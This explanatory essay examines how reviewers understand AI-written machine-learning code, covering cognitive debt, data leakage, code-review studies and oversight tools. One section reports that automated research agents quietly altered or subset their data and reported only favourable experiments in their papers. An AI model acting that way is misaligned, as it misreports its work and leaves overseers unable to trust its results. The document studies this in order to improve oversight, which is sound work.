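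Too little checking is the weakest of the three explanations, at least if checking means running tests. Authorship and engagement are harder to separate because writing code usually requires thinking about it. Researchers could give everyone the same generated code and randomly assign some people to retype it, some to explain each part and some only to test it. If people who explained the code understood it as well as people who write code from scratch, authorship would matter mainly because it makes people think.

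### What "cognitive debt" means

Several of these researchers call the gap in understanding a debt. The comparison comes from Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared releasing immature code to borrowing money, because it saves time at first but can slow development later. *Cognitive debt* extends the idea to what people fail to learn, but Oertel and colleagues surveyed the literature and found that authors use the term for different things.

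Kosmyna and colleagues introduced the term "cognitive debt" in a 2025 study of essay writing, where it meant a decline in a person's mental engagement. Margaret-Anne Storey, in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), uses it for the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system. Tavantzis and colleagues define it as the gap between what a person or team understands and what their present or future work requires them to understand. Oertel and colleagues narrow this definition to one person and one task. Alakmeh and colleagues prefer "comprehension debt", the gap between the code developers can produce with AI and what they understand.

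A person can have a cognitive debt under one of these definitions but not another. A skilled programmer who opens a colleague's code for the first time has one as Oertel and colleagues define it, even if no AI was involved, but not as Kosmyna and colleagues define it. Evidence for one kind of debt is therefore not evidence for the others. The fault-finding experiment tested how well individuals understood particular code, while Shen and Tamkin's quiz is closer to a test of lasting skills. None of the experiments above measured what a team knows collectively.

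In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people took 14 and a half minutes on average to program with AI and almost 25 minutes without it. After using AI, they spent half a minute longer looking for faults but missed more of them. In working software, dealing with a missed fault can take far longer than the ten minutes saved. The participants were also reading a single method soon after producing it. These problems could be much worse for someone returning months later to a system with thousands of generated methods.

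### Whether AI explanations help

The assistants in most of these experiments could have explained the code, but people often didn't ask. Other tools offer explanations without being asked. *Faster but Not Wiser* describes Ivie, which attaches short explanations to newly generated code, and cites a 2024 study of it as evidence that AI can help people understand new programs. Oertel and colleagues mention a study by Chou and colleagues in which 16 people used a tool that drew agent-written projects as graphs. The tool shifted their understanding towards the relations between components, which are hard to see when reading one file at a time.

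Shen and Tamkin's results also suggest that explanations are useful. The twelve participants who either asked only conceptual questions or asked for explanations of generated code averaged about 69 per cent on the quiz, close to the 67 per cent for people without AI. Asking for explanations may therefore have prevented a loss without producing a gain.

White and colleagues tested the benefit more directly, because every student read some programs with AI and others without it. The students averaged 3.22 out of 4 on comprehension questions with AI and 3.23 without. Students got perfect scores on about half of the tests, which left little room for improvement, so explanations might still help with harder code. The researchers wrote the programs themselves, so the study tested AI explanations rather than AI-written code.

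Most of the students used the explanations as a guide while reading the code, but roughly a quarter largely read the explanations instead. One reported missing "a lot of vital information" as a result. An explanation can supply what code leaves out, such as why a business treats some customers differently, and that could help a newcomer build a situation model. People who requested the code themselves usually know this already. They are more likely to need help with how the code runs, such as an explanation that follows one input through a loop. If they read only that a routine sorts a list, they learn no more than they would from its name, and a faulty sort could have the same explanation.

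## Which models reviewers of AI-written machine-learning code build

A machine-learning script often ends by printing a number, such as the accuracy of a classifier. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases into categories. For example, it might use blood measurements to tell which patients are ill. The order program's average describes the clients in the file, so anyone can check it by hand. People use an accuracy score as evidence of how well the classifier will do on patients it has never seen, and a reviewer can't check that just by rerunning the script.

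### What each model contains

A training script loads labelled examples and passes them to the classifier in small groups called *batches*. For each batch, the script calculates a *loss*, a number that rises as the predictions get worse, and then adjusts the classifier's settings to lower the loss. An evaluation script tries out the finished classifier on *test data*, examples that the programmer kept out of training.

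| Part of the code | Program model | Situation model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loading | Which files the script reads and which rows it drops | Who the patients are and how they came to be in the data |
| Batching | How many examples go into a batch, and in what order | Whether several examples come from the same patient |
| Loss | What the formula calculates and which values it averages | Which mistakes matter most, such as missing a sick patient |
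| Update | When the script changes the settings | What the classifier is learning to do |
| Evaluation | Which rows the script tests and what it divides by what | What the printed number is evidence for |

A software engineer who is new to machine learning could follow everything in the middle column and know little of the right-hand one. A doctor who asked for the classifier might have the opposite problem. Someone who requests the script from a coding agent also starts with much of the situation model, but may never have thought about the part in the last row of the table.

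### A working program with a false result

Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, give a short Python program that finds a pattern in random data. In plainer notation, and with patients in place of unnamed rows, it does this:

```
1  data   = 200 patients with 10,000 random measurements each
2  labels = 200 coin flips, one for each patient
3  best   = the 25 measurements most closely related to the labels
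4  split the patients into 150 for training and 50 for testing
5  fit a classifier to the training patients, using only best
6  predict the labels of the test patients
7  print the share of correct predictions
```

Nobody can predict coin flips, so the program should print about 0.5. It printed 0.76, or 38 correct predictions out of 50. Someone guessing at random would do that well about once in 6,500 attempts.

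The mistake is on line 3, which picks the measurements using all 200 patients. With that many patients, a random measurement typically has a correlation of about 0.07 (1/√200) with the labels, in either direction. But the program chooses from 10,000 measurements, and by luck the best 25 will have correlations of about 0.21 or more. Because line 3 uses the test patients too, these chance correlations hold among them as well as among the training patients. The classifier learns the correlations from the training patients and does better on the test patients because of them, but they would not help with a new patient.

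To fix the program, its author would split the patients first and then choose measurements using only the training patients. The score would then fall to about 0.5.

The same mistake can affect *cross-validation*, in which a script divides the data into, say, ten parts and tests the classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. *K-fold cross-validation*, a Stanford course page, describes a researcher who uses all the data to pick the 20 most significant of 1,000 gene measurements and only then cross-validates. The page refers readers to the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman. In the textbook's simulation, with 50 cases and 5,000 random predictors, cross-validation estimates the error at about 3 per cent when the true error is 50 per cent.

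Every line of the patient program does what its author intended. A reviewer with a good program model could describe all seven lines, including that line 3 comes before line 4, without seeing a problem. To find the problem, the reviewer also has to know that the score indicates how well the classifier will perform on new patients only if the test patients' labels had no influence on the classifier.

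### A clear purpose and the wrong axis

A reviewer can also understand the purpose of a line and miss what it does. Suppose a classifier gives each of two photos a score for "cat" and a score for "dog", and the next line should turn each photo's scores into probabilities by dividing them by their total:

```
probabilities = scores / sum(scores, axis=0)
```

The scores are in a *tensor*, a grid of numbers whose dimensions programmers call axes. Each row is for one photo and each column is for one animal. The setting `axis=0` adds up each column, but the line should add up each row.

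| | Scores (cat, dog) | Correct probabilities | What the line calculates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photo A | 6, 2 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.67 |
| Photo B | 9, 1 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.33 |

The program now labels photo A as a dog. It doesn't crash, because the result is still a grid with two rows and two columns. A reviewer who sees the name `probabilities` and a division by a sum will immediately and correctly recognise the code's purpose. As with the sorting routine that stops too early, the familiar pattern gives the reviewer no reason to work through the details.

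### Questions that separate the two failures

A team could ask a reviewer these questions about the two examples before accepting an approval:

| Question | Answer | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many patients does line 3 use? | 200 | Program model |
| Does line 5 train on any test patients? | No | Program model |
| What score should we expect if the labels are coin flips? | About 0.5 | Situation model |
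| Does the printed score show how well the classifier will do on new patients? | No | Both |
| Should photo A's probabilities depend on photo B? | No | Situation model |
| Do they depend on it in this code? | Yes | Program model |

A reviewer who knows how many patients line 3 uses and still trusts the printed score has understood the code but not the claim. Another reviewer may know that the claim requires independent photos but assume that they are independent without checking the code. The question about line 5 is worth asking partly because its answer is misleading. Many people check whether the classifier trains on test patients, and a reviewer who finds that it never does may stop looking for other mistakes.

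### Leakage in notebooks and automated research

Programmers call the fault in the patient program *data leakage*, because information from the test data reaches the training process. Yang and colleagues built a tool that detects three common forms of leakage and ran it on more than 100,000 public notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. They found leakage in nearly 30 per cent of the notebooks, including some tutorials and competition entries that other people may copy.

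Yang and colleagues note that preparing training and test data together often makes little difference in practice, so this doesn't mean that 30 per cent of the results were badly wrong. The notebooks predate today's coding agents, so people made these mistakes without them.

AI systems that carry out whole research projects make related mistakes. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented task so that the systems couldn't have seen the answers during training. Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes created their own data or used only part of the data they were given, without mentioning it in the papers they wrote. When choosing which experiments to report, both favoured those with good test results, even when the training or validation results were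 weak.

Selecting experiments this way inflates the score even if the code for each experiment is correct. Twenty classifiers that guess at random on 50 test patients will average about 50 per cent, but the best of the twenty will typically score about 63 per cent. A reviewer can't discover this by reading only the selected script, however carefully. A good situation model of machine-learning code has to include how many other scripts the system tried.

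### How experienced reviewers read a change

Most reviewers see a *pull request* rather than a whole script. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a project's code, with a title and a description. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird reported in 2013 that understanding the change was reviewers' main difficulty.

In *Code Review Comprehension*, Gonçalves, Rani et al. (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers carry out 25 real reviews while thinking aloud. Colleagues had recommended most of the reviewers as especially good. The researchers analysed the recordings using Letovsky's three layers: the goals, the implementation and the links between them.

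In 23 of the reviews, the reviewer gathered context before inspecting the code, and in 21 they used the title and description. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) also describes reviewers orienting themselves before they read the changed code, which gave them expectations they often only had to confirm. For example, one reviewer read that a change added a counter for a certain kind of data loading, guessed that it would count the loads in each request and log them, and found code that did so. Another approved a change after saying it was "pretty much what I expected to see".

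The reviewers read small changes from top to bottom. For changes of more than about 180 lines, they usually divided the code into parts or started with whatever seemed easiest or most important. Some settled for a superficial understanding of a very large change and relied on the automated tests. The patient program could easily pass such tests, since it runs without errors and prints a plausible number.

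These reviewers requested changes in 11 of the 25 reviews and approved only five, so they didn't approve everything that looked familiar. They also compared the code with their own idea of a good solution, which is similar to the cross-referencing Pennington saw in her best readers. But Gonçalves and colleagues didn't test whether the reviewers understood the code correctly, and the study wasn't about machine learning or AI-written changes.

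### When an agent wrote the change

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found no recorded review for 61 per cent of the pull requests, and a human took part in reviewing only about 16 per cent.

In projects that had pull requests from both agents and humans, a human took part in reviewing 30 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 31 per cent of the humans'. The figures above make human review of agents' work look rarer, but they compare projects that differ. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes told an AI tool to do something, such as fix a formatting error, but under 2 per cent of their comments on humans' changes did. The other comments weren't necessarily careful evaluations, because Duma and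 colleagues counted "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) among them.

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) sorted comments on particular lines of code into Bacchelli and Bird's categories. When human reviewers began a discussion of human-written code, 31 per cent of their comments asked about things like the reasons for a decision, compared with 17 per cent for agent-written code. Reviewers of agent-written code were also more likely to propose a change without asking a question or pointing out a weakness.

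Reviewers seem to ask fewer questions about agents' code than about human authors' code. Perhaps they try less hard to understand code when no human author can explain it. They may also find the agents' code clearer, or think it is quicker to give an agent an instruction than to ask it a question. We can't tell from the number of questions which model the reviewers had, but each question to a human author is a chance to learn the reason for a design.

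### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers describe themselves as more careful with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. For AI changes, 55 per cent said that reasoning through critical cases themselves would be enough evidence for approval, compared with 29 per cent for human changes. If they still had doubts, 44 per cent would block an AI change, compared with 19 per cent for a human one.

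To reason through a critical case, a reviewer follows it through the code, which builds a program model and usually tests that model against the code's purpose. If reviewers did this routinely, many would have connected their program and situation models. But the survey relied on self-reports, and people who say a kind of evidence would be sufficient may not collect it when they are busy.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, an organisation for software engineering leaders. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if companies think their reviewers can't cope. Only 26 per cent of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Some 58 per cent said they understood the intent "but not every detail", and 11 per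 cent said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Yet 82 per cent said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code.

The answer about intent sounds like a situation model without much of a program model. But a reviewer of an evaluation script has to know much more than the intent of a change. "This selects the most informative measurements" accurately describes the intent of line 3, but it leaves out how the selection affects what the score means.

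### Review at the leading laboratories

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. It also finds that no leading laboratory publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what agents produce.

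Outsiders can study open-source AI projects more easily. Bodkin and colleagues compared review in such projects in early 2024 and mid-2026. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes. The typical regular contributor submitted 183 per cent more code. If both trends applied to the same code, reviewers would be writing about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code.

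The fall for both kinds of change suggests that the volume of code matters more than whether a particular change came from AI. Reviewers may also have had less to say because automatic tools had already dealt with minor problems. Still, a reviewer who spends the same time on three times as much code can't follow as much of it in detail.

### Three possible kinds of understanding

No published study appears to have directly measured which of the two models people build when they review AI-written machine-learning code, but evidence about code review in general makes some answers more likely than others.

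Reviewers may mostly guess the purpose from names and summaries. When Gonçalves and colleagues watched reviewers, most read the description first, and most people in the LeadDev survey said they grasped the intent but not every detail. Agents also write fluent descriptions. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) reports that reviewers respond faster to agents' pull requests when the descriptions are more structured, though those changes may also have been simpler. But the experienced reviewers often objected to something, and people say they trust AI-written changes less than other changes.

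Reviewers may instead build a program model of only the changed lines. Review tools encourage this by showing a *diff*, a display of the lines that a change adds and removes. Experienced reviewers read short diffs in order, and the comments Zhong and colleagues studied belong to particular blocks of code. A local program model may be useless for finding leakage. If an agent adds line 3 of the patient program to a project that already contains the split on line 4, perhaps in another file, the diff shows correct code and nothing suspicious. Large changes also make a complete program model less likely, and 67 per cent of the LeadDev respondents said pull requests had grown.

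Ideally, a reviewer would cross-reference the two models, knowing what the score is supposed to show and having checked that the code produces a score that shows it. Some of the reviewers who compared changes with their expectations probably came close. They typically knew their projects well and had often discussed the change with its author beforehand. In the LeadDev survey, only 18 per cent said that reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system. Reviewers who didn't work with the agent themselves are also in the same position as Oertel and colleagues' participants who read unseen code. Those participants had no existing model of the code and had to trace it and judge it against the task description.

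In an ordinary review, the reviewer therefore most likely takes the purpose from the description and builds a program model of the lines they chose to read. Cross-referencing is probably common only for small changes in familiar projects. With machine-learning code, even a reviewer who cross-references may compare the code with the wrong thing, because the description gives the purpose of the change and the error is in what the result means. This last point is an inference from how leakage works, and researchers could test it by giving reviewers the patient program as a pull request and asking them the questions above.

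### Which model the tools support

In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that maps a project and highlights the parts and connections an agent has added, changed or removed. Twelve developers used it on their own projects for a week. One was extending a set of scripts for evaluating a machine-learning system. Training seemed to run, but the results barely improved. The developer saw on the map that the agent had not updated the data-loading and evaluation scripts.

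Such maps help reviewers build a program model on a large scale, including how data passes between modules. An ordinary diff does this badly. The maps could reveal a leak if they were detailed enough to show test data flowing into the selection step, but the reviewer would still have to know that test data shouldn't be used there. Ten of the 12 developers said the tool made them more confident in their understanding of the code. Sahni and colleagues didn't test that understanding, and we know from earlier experiments that confident readers can be wrong.

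Other tools try to direct reviewers' attention. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) argues that diffs show what changed but not which parts to trust, and proposes marking the risky parts. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, developed the idea with researchers at Lund University and 17 practitioners. Marking a line as risky gives the reviewer a reason to build a program model of it, which might have been enough to catch the wrong axis. But line 3 of the patient program looks harmless by itself, so a tool would have to analyze the whole script to mark it.

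An agent's explanation mainly supports the situation model, and the reviewer can't tell from the explanation alone whether it is true. Such an account may also reveal little about how the work was done. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for methodological errors in the AI systems' research. The model was right 51 per cent of the time when it saw only the finished paper, and 74 per cent when it also saw the code and the logs of what the system had done. A human might do better or worse, but the paper left out many of the decisions that mattered. A more useful explanation would include which patients each step used and how many versions the agent tried, with links to the code and logs.

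Leakage detectors analyze the data flow directly. Yang and colleagues' tool distinguishes operations that treat each row separately from those that combine information across rows, as line 3 does, and checks whether the combined information reaches the training step. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) describes an extension for a popular code editor that finds leaks in notebooks and can repair them. These tools can protect a reviewer who has neither model, but only from certain leaks. For example, someone has to know enough about the hospital's records to notice that the same patient appears in both the training and test data under different record numbers.

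Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people instead, through a *comprehension audit*. An independent expert would choose a piece of work and ask those responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they failed, any release that depended on the work would be halted. Nobody has tried this at a leading laboratory yet. To pass, they would need a deep understanding of the design, the code and the research process, but only "good familiarity" with the findings and the analysis of results. That seems the wrong priority for evaluation code, because people can understand every line and still be wrong about the finding.

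Reviewers can also run two simple checks. They can shuffle the labels at the start of a script, so that there is nothing left to learn, and run it again. The score should drop to the level of guessing, but the patient program's score would stay well above 0.5. They can also run the photo classifier on photo A alone, and the faulty line will give both "cat" and "dog" a probability of 1.
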